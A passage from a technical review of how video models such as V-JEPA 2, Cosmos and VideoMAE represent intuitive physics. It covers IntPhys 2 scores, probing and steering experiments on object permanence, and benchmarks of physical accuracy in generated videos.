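*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple scenes of IntPhys with photorealistic ones and added moving cameras, so an object may disappear because the camera turns away or passes behind a wall. In every scene an object goes out of view, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The 1,416 videos test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and structure).

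Each scene has four versions, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick. It should bounce off, so rolling straight on is impossible. Without the brick, the ball can roll straight on but can't suddenly change direction. Because each motion is possible in one version and impossible in another, a model can't do well by always finding the same motion more surprising.

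People judged 96% of the 1,012 videos in the main set correctly, while most models scored close to 50%. V-JEPA fell from 98.3% on IntPhys to 53.8%, V-JEPA 2 from 87.2% to 57.5%, and Cosmos-Predict1-4B from 85.4% to 49.4%. The next table gives the percentage correct with a fixed camera and then with a moving one.

| | Permanence | Immutability | Continuity | Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 / 99 | 97 / 90 | 99 / 94 | 96 / 95 |
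| V-JEPA | 63 / 68 | 52 / 56 | 50 / 57 | 50 / 52 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 60 / 57 | 56 / 59 | 58 / 75 | 46 / 59 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 52 / 41 | 51 / 48 | 54 / 50 | 48 / 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 / 59 | 60 / 64 | 55 / 55 | 56 / 56 |

Even these low scores overstate how well the models do, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and report the best result in each column. The V-JEPA models' permanence and continuity scores come from only 52 pairs with a fixed camera and 68 with a moving one. If a model guessed at random in 12 independent runs, its best score on that many pairs would average about 60%. Runs of the same model aren't independent, so the best score expected from guessing is actually lower. Still, only V-JEPA's permanence scores and V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity stand out from guessing.

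The same calculation for the whole main set gives about 54%, almost exactly V-JEPA's score. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on a separate set of 344 videos, which the researchers used only once, with the best settings. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) later tested four models on IntPhys 2, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 54%. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and another trained on 472 hours from cameras worn by young children scored 50%. Training on more data of the same general kind evidently isn't enough to do well on this benchmark. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores, especially those of the commercial language models,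 are a poor guide to how current models would do.

### Why scores fell on IntPhys 2

Cluttered scenes can't explain most of the drop. V-JEPA scored lower on the easy part of IntPhys 2 (52%), which shows brightly coloured spheres and cubes on a tiled floor under an open sky, than on the hard part (57%), which has realistic objects and busy backgrounds. Camera movement isn't the main cause either, since both V-JEPA models did slightly better overall with a moving camera than with a fixed one.

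Longer disappearances are a better candidate. V-JEPA did best with a window of less than three seconds, which Bordes and colleagues say is too short for most of the scenes. V-JEPA 2 did best with an eight-second window, on videos about ten seconds long, but still scored only 57.5%.

A longer context doesn't ensure that a model uses everything in it. In one test scene, a ball rolls behind an occluder, and in the impossible versions it never comes out. The researchers gave V-JEPA a context that reached back almost 200 frames, far enough to include the ball before it disappeared. V-JEPA's surprise rose when the ball came into view and sped up, but was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came out as expected.

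Cosmos had a different problem with the same scene. When it was given two frames per second, its tokenizer lost the ball a few frames into the clip, while the ball was still visible in the original video, so the model had no ball to track. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the ball was too small for the tokenizer to preserve. At six frames per second, the ball lasted longer but began to fade as it approached the occluder.

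Failures of perception and memory can therefore explain at least some of the errors. Nobody has yet varied how long an object disappears while keeping the rest of an IntPhys 2 scene the same. Until someone does, the drop in performance from IntPhys to IntPhys 2 shows that the models' competence is patchy, but we can't tell why.

### How scoring affects the result

Pairwise scores can look excellent when a model could not judge the same videos one at a time. A single video has no partner to cancel out the effects of its own objects and movement. Garrido and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on the private part of IntPhys, which has 3,600 videos per principle. These are the error rates for the largest V-JEPA and for people recruited online:

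| Principle | V-JEPA, pairs | V-JEPA, single videos | Humans, single videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 21.9% | 26% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 29.7% | 38% |

The single-video error is the chance that a random possible video gets a higher surprise score than a random impossible one, so guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA did better than people on both tests, but its near-perfect scores depend on comparing videos in pairs. On IntPhys 2, people also rated single videos, while the V-JEPA models and Cosmos were scored on pairs. The gap between people and models is therefore probably wider than the table of scores suggests, although each person saw all four versions of a scene and could have compared them from memory.

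Using maximum rather than average surprise can even make a model look much worse in one setting than in another. In continuity scenes where the impossible event happened behind an occluder, V-JEPA's pairwise error was 25.6% with maximum surprise and 0.19% with average surprise. When the event was in plain view, both errors were below 0.2%. The average shows that V-JEPA's predictions contain the relevant information even when the event is hidden, whereas the maximum alone would suggest that it had learned continuity much less well for hidden objects than for visible ones. The maximum may be misleading here because the largest spike in surprise often comes from something other than the impossible event, such as an object entering the picture.

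Measured surprise also depends on what the researcher compares. Cosmos scored at chance on IntPhys when Bordes and colleagues measured its errors in pixels, but about 85% when they compared the internal codes from which it builds its images. VideoMAEv2's poor results might also be partly due to measuring its surprise in pixels, so they are weak evidence that models trained to predict pixels learn less physics.

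Garrido and colleagues also chose the context length for each principle, reporting results for the one that scored best. They argue that this shows whether the model has the necessary information, but infants receive no such adjustment. With a fixed context of two frames, V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly. Scores varied most with context length on GRASP. The untrained networks' scores varied there too, so some of that variation probably comes from quirks of the videos.

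A context of two frames also changes what a permanence test measures. The ball is visible in the context, and the model predicts the next 14 frames in one step. During those frames the ball may pass behind a screen and come out again, without the model having to remember a ball that has left its context. At the frame rate used for IntPhys, this applies to disappearances of less than two seconds.

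Even a well-chosen score can pick up differences that have nothing to do with physics. Untrained networks averaged 58.4% on GRASP's support scenes, and their scores varied widely. GRASP's videos are meant to be judged one at a time, by people or models, so the videos in a pair don't match perfectly. IntPhys avoids this by aligning each pair pixel by pixel and storing every frame without video compression.

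Su and colleagues plotted surprise over time for pairs from IntPhys 2 and found that the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, even in a pair that every V-JEPA model had classified correctly. The models may have been right by luck, because random noise can determine the result when a model barely distinguishes the two events.

### What a high score supports

V-JEPA's average score of 98% on IntPhys is evidence that its expectations don't depend on particular objects or colours. The benchmark randomizes the number of objects and their shapes, colours and textures, and V-JEPA had never seen its simulated scenes in training. A model that had only memorized its training clips would have trouble scoring that high. But IntPhys contains only a few kinds of event, so it is a much weaker test of whether a model applies one principle across many settings.

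Some violations also take more knowledge to detect than others. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained small latent predictors on simulated control tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block across a surface. Surprise rose sharply in all three test environments when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. It rose less when an object changed colour, and that increase wasn't statistically significant.

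The jump breaks continuity, but a model could detect it by learning only that objects move a short distance between frames, without knowing that a ball behind a screen must follow a connected path. Maes and colleagues take the weaker response to colour as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. But the model may have stopped encoding colour because it is of little use for predicting how a block moves. The same cause might explain why V-JEPA showed no significant gain on colour constancy in GRASP. Video generators trained on coloured balls tended instead to preserve colour at the expense of shape and speed.

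A model could also detect some broader violations using narrow rules. It could pass many object permanence scenes if it had learned only that an object moving behind a screen soon comes out on the other side. Even high scores in every setting would not rule out a collection of such rules. Measurements of internal states also suggest that accuracy on IntPhys need not reflect whether a model represents the hidden object.

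A V-JEPA trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of tutorial videos scored above 70% on each of the three principles in IntPhys, which gives some idea of how much experience the test requires. A V-JEPA trained only on short clips of hand actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance. This suggests that the kind of video matters, although the hand-action dataset was also far smaller than the full set of tutorials.

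Su and colleagues found that the same model, trained on 128 hours of video, scored 54% on IntPhys 2. It had learned enough to recognize brief violations in simple scenes, but not longer and more varied ones. This result would be expected if the model had learned physical principles piecemeal, but also if it had learned a general principle and could remember only a few seconds.

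## What a model's internal states hold about physics

A surprise score reduces everything a model predicts about a clip to one number. V-JEPA's scores on IntPhys show that its prediction error usually rises when a ball fails to reappear, but they don't show whether the model represents the ball while it is out of sight. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's internal activations, usually with a probe.

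### Decodable information and used information

The Large version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers, each of which outputs a list of 1,024 numbers for every small block of video. To probe a layer, researchers run labelled clips through the network without changing its weights and average that layer's lists over each clip to get a vector $h$. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for impossible clips and negative for possible ones. If the probe also classifies new clips correctly, the label is decodable from that layer.

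The pixels already contain everything needed to identify an impossible event, so whether a probe can decode that information from a model's internal states depends on the form it takes there. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it succeeds, the model must have done most of the processing needed to identify the event. A more powerful probe, such as a small network, can find information in less convenient forms, but the probe may have learned to solve the task on its own.

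A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, so to show that the model uses what the probe finds, researchers have to change the relevant activations and check whether the forecast changes. A probe can also miss information that a model uses, as with drag in Tan and colleagues' simulation.

### Where impossible events become separable in V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (Large, Huge and Giant) to distinguish possible from impossible clips in IntPhys. Probes on the early layers performed close to chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to 85–95%. The rise occurred at nearly the same relative depth in all three sizes and for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and then declined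 towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone, but the change may not be specific to physics. A probe that detected shuffled frames showed a similar rise at that depth, while probes that counted objects or classified ordinary images did not. The layers may therefore combine information over time for many purposes, including detecting impossible events.

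To see which quantities the network represents, the researchers rendered 392 short clips, each showing a ball moving at constant speed, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction reliably only from the zone onwards. Before the zone, the signals for direction were tied to particular places in the image. After it, a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half, so the network encoded direction in much the same way wherever the ball was.

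Probes could also read acceleration from the early layers. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't calculate acceleration from velocity the way a physics simulator might. Their clips can't establish this, because every accelerating ball started from rest and every clip lasted the same time. A ball with twice the acceleration therefore covered twice the distance at twice the average speed, and a probe could have estimated acceleration from either.

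### A compact law or distributed features

A physics simulator stores a ball's velocity in two or three numbers and uses them for every calculation that needs velocity. Joseph and colleagues looked for something similar in V-JEPA 2 and did not find it. They trained a probe to read direction from the model's activations, removed the component the probe had used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took 40 to 50 rounds in the zone and up to 80 near the output. For probes that separated possible from impossible events, it took about 20 rounds.

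Shifting the activations along the component used by a single probe left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target. Shifting all the components together brought it within half a degree. The network therefore spreads direction over many features, though this test did not measure the effect on the model's forecasts.

The components for direction and for possible-versus-impossible judgements overlapped no more than random sets of components would. Joseph and colleagues conclude from this that the network does not reuse direction to make these judgements. That conclusion is too strong, because the network could use direction to detect an impossible event and store the result elsewhere, just as a program that multiplies width by height stores the area separately from both.

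The researchers also tested whether the two abilities depend on the same processing. Transformers exchange information between video blocks through a mechanism called attention. Within the zone, the researchers stopped each block from receiving information from nearby blocks, then probed again.

| Attention removed | Direction ($R^2$) | IntPhys accuracy | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
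| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both, shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues interpret these losses as evidence of a shared mechanism. The table only partly supports that claim. Local attention matters for both abilities, but in different ways. Removing attention to nearby times brought IntPhys performance close to chance but left direction largely readable, whereas the last condition made direction nearly unreadable but left IntPhys performance above chance.

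V-JEPA 2 therefore appears to encode motion in distributed features, with no sign of a compact law. This doesn't show that it learned physics piecemeal, because a network could apply one principle in every setting and still spread the relevant quantities over a hundred features. Joseph and colleagues compare V-JEPA 2's code for direction to the one in the primate visual cortex, where many neurons, each with a preferred direction, jointly represent motion. A more relevant test would be to train a probe on balls behind screens and see whether it also detects balls in boxes.

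### Steering

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change a network's judgement as well as read it. Alam trained linear probes on the 12-layer VideoMAE-base and added a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the model's activations. A multiple of one sign raised the average probability that the probe assigned to "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.00, and a multiple of the opposite sign lowered it to almost zero. The intervention worked in the first six layers and had no effect in the last six.

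This is a weak causal test, because Alam measured the result with the same probe that had supplied the vector. If $v$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert,$$

so adding $v$ at the probe's own layer must raise the score, whatever the network does with the information. The probe read the sixth layer, which changes to later layers cannot reach, so the sharp boundary was also inevitable. A stronger test would check whether the intervention makes VideoMAE reconstruct a missing ball in the hidden part of a clip.

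The probe may not have detected much physics. Its accuracy was 70.1% at the best layer and 69.8% at the first, which suggests that it relied largely on simple visual differences. Alam also trained separate probes for the three IntPhys principles and found that their weight vectors were 76° to 86° apart. These angles may not reflect a separate mechanism for each principle, because each probe was trained on fewer than a hundred clips, and two probes trained on different clips of the same principle might differ just as much.

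### Physics inside video generators

Probing a video generator is harder because it starts from noise and doesn't normally process an existing clip. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) compressed existing clips in the usual way, then applied the generator's own updates in reverse to turn them into noise over 100 steps. They recorded the activations along the way and trained linear probes on them to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

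Linear probes averaged 81% accuracy on a small version of the generator Wan and 71% on V-JEPA 2 Large, across layers and the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks. Two other generators, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, also scored higher than V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed video, before it entered the generator, was at chance, so the transformer must have put the information into a form that a linear probe could read, though it was trained only to remove noise.

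The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less informative than it looks, because averaging over layers lowers the score of a network whose early layers are at chance. For example, a network that scored 50% in the first third of its layers and 82% in the rest would average 71%. Joseph and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in V-JEPA 2.

The generators also held quantitative information. On the parabolic clips from Kang and colleagues' simulator, a linear fit to the activations in each network's best layer recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly for all three generators, and its initial velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the others. This shows that the activations describe the state of the ball, but not that the network contains the law that governs how the state changes.

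The paper's subtitle claims that these generators "know more than they show". Esmati and colleagues assessed generated clips only with their own probes and had no independent test of whether those clips violate physics. Evidence that they do has to come from other studies, such as that of Kang and colleagues. The network also has an easier task during probing than during generation, because it processes a finished clip that includes the frames before and after the impossible event. During generation, it has to produce those later frames. A network might detect that the two halves of a clip don't fit together and still be unable to produce the right ending.

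Esmati and colleagues found further evidence that the layers where information is easiest to read can differ from those that most affect the output. They added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used their probes to score the resulting clips. In Wan, physical plausibility fell most with noise in about the fourth to sixth of its 30 layers, but it was easiest to read around the 23rd. However, noise in an early layer disrupts everything computed after it, so the result doesn't show that the early layers are responsible for physics in particular.

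### How the choice of probe changes the ranking

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of probe to compare latent predictors, VideoMAE models that reconstruct pixels, and a video generator. Two of the probes, a linear probe and a small multilayer network, received activations averaged over the clip. The third, an attentive probe, was a small transformer that received the activations for each video block separately, so it could track changes over time.

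The researchers used IntPhys 2 and matched video pairs from the MVP benchmark. On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if the probe rated both possible clips above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. On MVP, the probe had to classify both clips in a pair correctly, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The table gives the percentages for the best layer with the linear, multilayer and attentive probes, in that order.

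| Model | IntPhys 2 | MVP |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48 / 46 / 65 | 48 / 88 / 95 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39 / 54 / 66 | 48 / 86 / 94 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 37 / 40 / 59 | 43 / 72 / 93 |
| VideoMAE | 31 / 35 / 74 | 36 / 65 / 92 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51 / 48 / 59 | 36 / 66 / 90 |
| LTX-Video | 50 / 45 / 48 | 50 / 69 / 83 |

On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE ranks last with the linear probe but first with the attentive one. LTX-Video is among the best models on both benchmarks with the linear probe and the worst on both with the attentive one. The choice of probe may partly explain why Esmati and colleagues, who used linear probes, found that generators did at least as well as latent predictors. The IntPhys 2 ranking is uncertain because the test set contained only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score with the attentive probe varied widely between training runs.

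The models may not score as high on MVP without the attentive probe. InfLevel and GRASP supplied about 97% of the pairs, and V-JEPA's surprise was right only 62% of the time on InfLevel and 66% on GRASP. V-JEPA's activations may contain information that its predictor doesn't use, or the probe, which trained on almost 3,000 pairs, may have learned what impossible clips in these benchmarks look like. Punzo and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what a probe can recover.

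### Reading a prediction about a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar avoid most of this difficulty by reading the model's own prediction without training a classifier. They call their method a belief probe, where "belief" means only which of two possible outcomes the prediction more closely resembles.

The researchers render two versions of a clip in which a ball moves in a straight line. In one, the ball keeps moving, and in the other it vanishes at a chosen frame. From that frame on, the two versions differ only in the strip along the ball's path. They remove this strip from the encoder's input from the same frame on, so V-JEPA 2's predictor has to fill it in from the earlier frames and the rest of the picture.

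They also give both complete versions to the encoder, which produces one set of features for a strip with the ball and another for a strip without it. If the prediction is closer to the features with the ball, they count a "present" decision. They repeat this for 60 scenes at each time step (two frames, or 0.27 seconds) and report the fraction of "present" decisions.

Random decisions would give a rate of 0.5. A model with no memory of the ball would probably fill the strip with background, however, and score close to zero. The researchers therefore included a control in which they hid the same strip but never drew a ball. These are the rates for V-JEPA 2 Huge, by the time since the object was last visible:

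| Hidden object | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| No ball, same strip | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| No ball, same place | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In every scene, the predictor's output after one step was closer to the version without the moving ball. The Large and Giant models lost the moving ball just as quickly, with rates of 0.00 and 0.17 at 0.27 seconds. The Huge model retained the stationary ball in some scenes, with an average rate of 0.41 from 0.53 seconds onwards. Copying the features from the last visible frame would have given a rate of about 0.97.

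Nothing covers the ball in these scenes. In the version where the ball continues, it stays in plain view, but the researchers withhold that part of the video from the model. The test is therefore closer to filling in missing footage than to following a ball behind a screen. Their tests with boxes are closer to ordinary object permanence, because an opaque box covers the ball.

### Why perception doesn't explain the loss

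The encoder represents a visible ball well. A linear probe on its features detected the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball's radius was four pixels. After a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe could still detect from the box's features whether it held a ball, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 over the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole window at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this isn't evidence of a memory that outlasts the window. But the predictor used the same kind of window, so it could have used the earlier frames too.

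When the box opened again after half a second, the predictor's "present" rate was 0.05, whether the box had moved or stayed still. To check whether their distance measure had caused this low rate, Xie and Alanwar trained a probe on the encoder's features and applied it to the predictor's output for the moving box. The probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after longer intervals.

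However, a probe trained on the predictor's output itself could distinguish scenes with a ball in the box from scenes without one at least 99% of the time. The output therefore carried information about the ball, but it lacked the features the encoder uses to mark a ball at that position. If the researchers had used only this probe, they might have concluded that the predictor kept track of the ball.

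The "present" rate hides a remaining trace of the ball. To measure it, Xie and Alanwar placed each prediction $\hat z$ on a scale between the features for the two versions:

$$a = \frac{(\hat z - z_{\text{absent}}) \cdot (z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}})}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the prediction matches the version with the ball, and 0 means it matches the version without it. For the moving ball, the Huge model averaged 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. The prediction was now closer to the version without the ball but still contained some trace of it. The drop from 0.92 to 0.00 in the table therefore makes the change in the prediction look more abrupt than it was.

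### How much of the picture the model can see

V-JEPA 2 trains on clips with most of the picture hidden, whereas the belief probe hides only a strip. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran another version that hid a block of the picture for the whole clip, let the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds, and hid a random 90% of the surroundings. The Huge model now kept representing the moving ball in 87–95% of scenes up to 1.1 seconds after it entered the block. The Large and Giant models still stopped representing it within 0.3 seconds.

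The physical event is the same in both versions, so the Huge model's failure in the first cannot be simply because it never learned that a moving ball keeps moving. When the area around the gap is visible, the predictor may fill the gap with similar background, and use the earlier frames only when it has little other information.

Another result supports this explanation. When the researchers let the model see the ball again in the last four frames, its "present" rate changed only in the step just before the ball reappeared, rising from 0.00 to 0.15. The predictor was shown the ball on both sides of the gap but did not connect the two appearances. Xie and Alanwar still treat the explanation as a hypothesis, because predictors trained on synthetic clips with the usual masks did keep the ball through the gap.

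### Boxes in two kinds of model

In Cosmos-Predict1-4B, evidence that the model remembered a ball in a closed box appeared in far more scenes when the box was still than when it moved. Compared with a control in which a ball left the picture as the box closed, the evidence favoured a remembered ball in 97% of still-box scenes after 1.07 seconds and 87% after 2.13 seconds. For moving boxes, the figures were 53% and 23%.

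The moving box also seemed to contain a remembered ball in at least 90% of scenes when compared with a box that had never held a ball. But a model could pass that comparison just by expecting a ball anywhere after seeing one. The control with a departing ball removes this possibility.

The results for Cosmos are consistent with the cruder rule that a hidden object stays where it was last seen. The researchers scored only the area inside the box, so they did not check whether Cosmos predicted that the ball would be at its old position after the box had moved away. They also ran Cosmos at a lower resolution than it was trained on. The results for V-JEPA 2 need a different explanation, since it usually lost track of the ball even when the box stayed still.

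### Training on one setting and testing others

Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. They hid the inside of the opened box, so the predictor had to fill in its contents. For a ball in a moving box, the "present" rate after half a second rose from 0.05 to 1.00 with training, and was also 1.00 after almost three seconds. The rate was zero when the box had never held a ball or the ball had left the picture. The encoder did not change during this training, so its features already contained what the predictor needed.

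A rate of 1.00 on such scenes is unsurprising because the training and test clips came from the same rendering program. With backgrounds from natural video, the rate was still 0.85 to 0.97. But in the earlier test with a strip hidden for part of the clip, the retrained predictor kept filling in a ball for up to 1.6 seconds even when the final frames showed the strip was empty. It may have learned to predict that balls persist, but not to revise that prediction when later frames contradict it.

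The more informative experiments left out the masks over the opened boxes. Xie and Alanwar trained predictors on three versions of the synthetic clips: one with normal motion, one with no motion, and one in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame. The table gives "present" rates for the Huge model, with ranges over the times tested, and pairwise accuracy on IntPhys.

| Training | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Stationary ball | Ball in a closed box | IntPhys |
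|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.17–1.00 | 0.00–0.17 | 84.2% |
| Normal motion | 0.88 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.30 | 94.3% |
| No motion | 0.18 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.30 | 93.8% |
| Random jumps | 0.58 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.30 | 88.7% |

Predictors trained on normal motion learned to retain both moving and stationary balls but still lost most balls in boxes, even though the training scenes contained boxes. Only training that hid the contents of opened boxes fixed this. We would expect this pattern if predictors learn separate regularities for separate settings.

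Nothing except the background persisted in the clips with random jumps, yet the predictor trained on them retained a stationary ball almost perfectly. It may have adapted to the style of the images or learned to copy what it last saw. The high rates for stationary balls therefore don't establish that a predictor learned object permanence, even in that one setting.

The separation was even clearer with natural video. Xie and Alanwar continued training the Large model with masks that covered the same area throughout a clip. Across three runs, it retained a moving ball after 0.8 seconds in 82–90% of scenes, but a stationary ball after 1.07 seconds in only 15–37%. When they added masks that began partway through the clip, along with some container clips, the rate rose to 100% for a stationary ball and fell to 32% for a moving one. In 82% of scenes, the prediction after this change was closest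 to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible.

The first kind of training taught the model to continue motion, and the second taught it mainly to leave objects in place. A model with one general principle of permanence should have handled both cases. This is some of the best evidence that a video model can learn parts of object permanence separately. However, the test scenes all came from one simple renderer and showed a ball moving along one line at one speed. The researchers have not repeated the belief probe on real footage of objects passing out of sight, and they ran the experiment with mixed masks only once.

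### IntPhys scores and hidden objects

Training on containers raised the Huge model's IntPhys accuracy from 84.2% to 93.3%, but better object permanence may not explain the gain. Training with normal motion and no masks over opened boxes raised accuracy to 94.3%, even though the predictors trained this way failed on closed boxes. Clips of randomly jumping objects accounted for almost half of the second gain, which suggests that familiarity with rendered images contributed.

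The differences between the training methods also depended on how Xie and Alanwar calculated surprise. When they took the lowest surprise over several context lengths, the predictor trained on random jumps did slightly better than the one trained on still scenes, reversing the order in the table. They could not reproduce the published V-JEPA scores with that method, so it is useful mainly for comparing their own models. On IntPhys 2, training on containers brought no improvement.

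A model can also track hidden objects better yet score worse on the benchmark. Xie and Alanwar pasted a coin onto the open palm in videos of real hands, then tested what the model predicted after the hand had closed and reopened. The original encoder was part of the problem, because its features revealed the coin with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.89 while the palm was open but only 0.56 to 0.59 once the hand had closed.

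Training only the predictor, on clips in which the coin either stayed in the hand or had never been there, taught it a shortcut. It predicted a coin in any hand that had held one, even if someone had removed the coin before the hand closed. Training the encoder too, and adding clips in which the coin was removed, produced models that distinguished all three cases without error on eight new events, though only three of these included a removed coin. These models scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys, well below chance.

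V-JEPA 2 failed on a coin hidden in a fist and a ball hidden in a box for different reasons, although both present the same physical problem. The encoder's features still showed that the ball was in the box, but the predictor hardly used them. The features held almost no information about the coin in the fist, so even a predictor with a general principle of object permanence would have had little to apply it to.

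## Measuring the physics in generated videos

Researchers can also test a video generator's physics by examining its finished videos. They can film a real event, give the generator the beginning, and compare its continuation with the rest of the recording. The recording is an objective standard, but a continuation can differ from it without breaking any physical law. Researchers can also measure a physical quantity in the generated video, such as a ball's acceleration, but this works only in simple scenes. Or they can ask people, or another AI model, whether the video looks physically right. These judges can assess almost any scene but may miss errors.

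### Comparison with filmed events

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed events covering solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. Three fixed cameras recorded each event twice, in eight-second clips. A video model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that segment if it can't take video as input, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. Most models also receive a description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.

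Three of the four metrics compare where things move. A program marks every pixel that changes noticeably between frames, which gives a mask $R$ for the real video and a mask $G$ for the generated one. The overlap between them is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|},$$

which is 1 when the masks match and 0 when they don't touch. One metric counts motion at a given place whenever it happens, another compares the masks frame by frame, and another takes account of how much motion each place has. The remaining metric is the squared difference between pixels.

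Two recordings of the same event differ because no two pushes are identical. The overlap between the two takes averaged 0.68 for where motion occurred and 0.54 when compared frame by frame. Motamed and colleagues scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100. The best of the eight models they tested, a version of VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, partly because it often cut to another view, which lowers the score even though a cut breaks no physical law.

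A score of 100 is an unfair standard for a generator that is given only one frame. One frame of a ball in the air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so a generator could produce motion that obeys physics but doesn't match the recorded path. VideoPoet's score fell to 20.3 when it received one frame instead of several.

Scores varied between areas of physics, and no model came close to the real videos in any of them. In every area, the models reproduced where motion occurred much better than when it occurred or how much there was. The differences between areas can't show whether a model learned a principle piecemeal, because water may be harder to draw than dominoes.

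Motamed and colleagues also measured visual realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each event and asking which was generated. Gemini chose correctly 87% of the time for the least convincing model and 56% for Sora. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and Physics-IQ scores was −0.46, which was not significant. But with so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant, and without Sora the published scores give a correlation of about +0.2. The study therefore doesn't establish that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, but it does show that a realistic video can be physically wrong. When the input showed a burning match being lowered into water, Runway Gen 3 generated a candle that appeared from nowhere and caught light.

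In the published version of the paper, Motamed and colleagues checked their scores against people's judgements on 25 events. People almost always found the real video more plausible than a generated one. When comparing two generators, people preferred the higher-scoring one in three of four pairings, including VideoPoet over Sora by 19 to 6.

Newer systems score higher than those originally tested. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) reports 38.3 for the generator Wan2.2-14B, and 44.9 when the input also spells out the sequence of events. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) revised the benchmark with better prompts, cleaner motion masks and a different way of combining scores, so its results aren't comparable with the original ones. On this version, *K2V* (2026) lists 51.1 for FLUX 3 and 50.0 for Odyssey 3 Pro, and reports 55.0 for its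 own system.

The score of 55.0 is weak evidence about what a video generator has learned. In *K2V*, a separate planner works out the state of the scene at chosen moments, and Wan2.2-14B only fills in the motion between them, so the planner may supply much of the physics.

### Different settings for one principle

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes that each test mainly one of four things: motion, object permanence, support, or how apparent size changes with distance. Most of these scenes are simulated, with 25 videos for each kind. The researchers give a model the opening frames, track each object in the model's continuation, and compute the overlap with the object's true position. The next table gives this overlap for object permanence in four of Nvidia's Cosmos models.

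| Setting | Cosmos-1 7B | Cosmos-2 2B | Cosmos-2 14B | Cosmos-2.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object passes behind thin columns | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Ball rolls behind a block, between two walls | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Ball bounces behind a raised block | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Object passes behind one wall | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Small ball bounces behind a larger one | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

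Cosmos-2.5 averages 0.38 on permanence, but it scores 0.74 with the columns and only 0.10 with the single wall. In both settings an object crosses the picture and passes out of sight, so a model that had learned permanence as a general principle should apply it to both.

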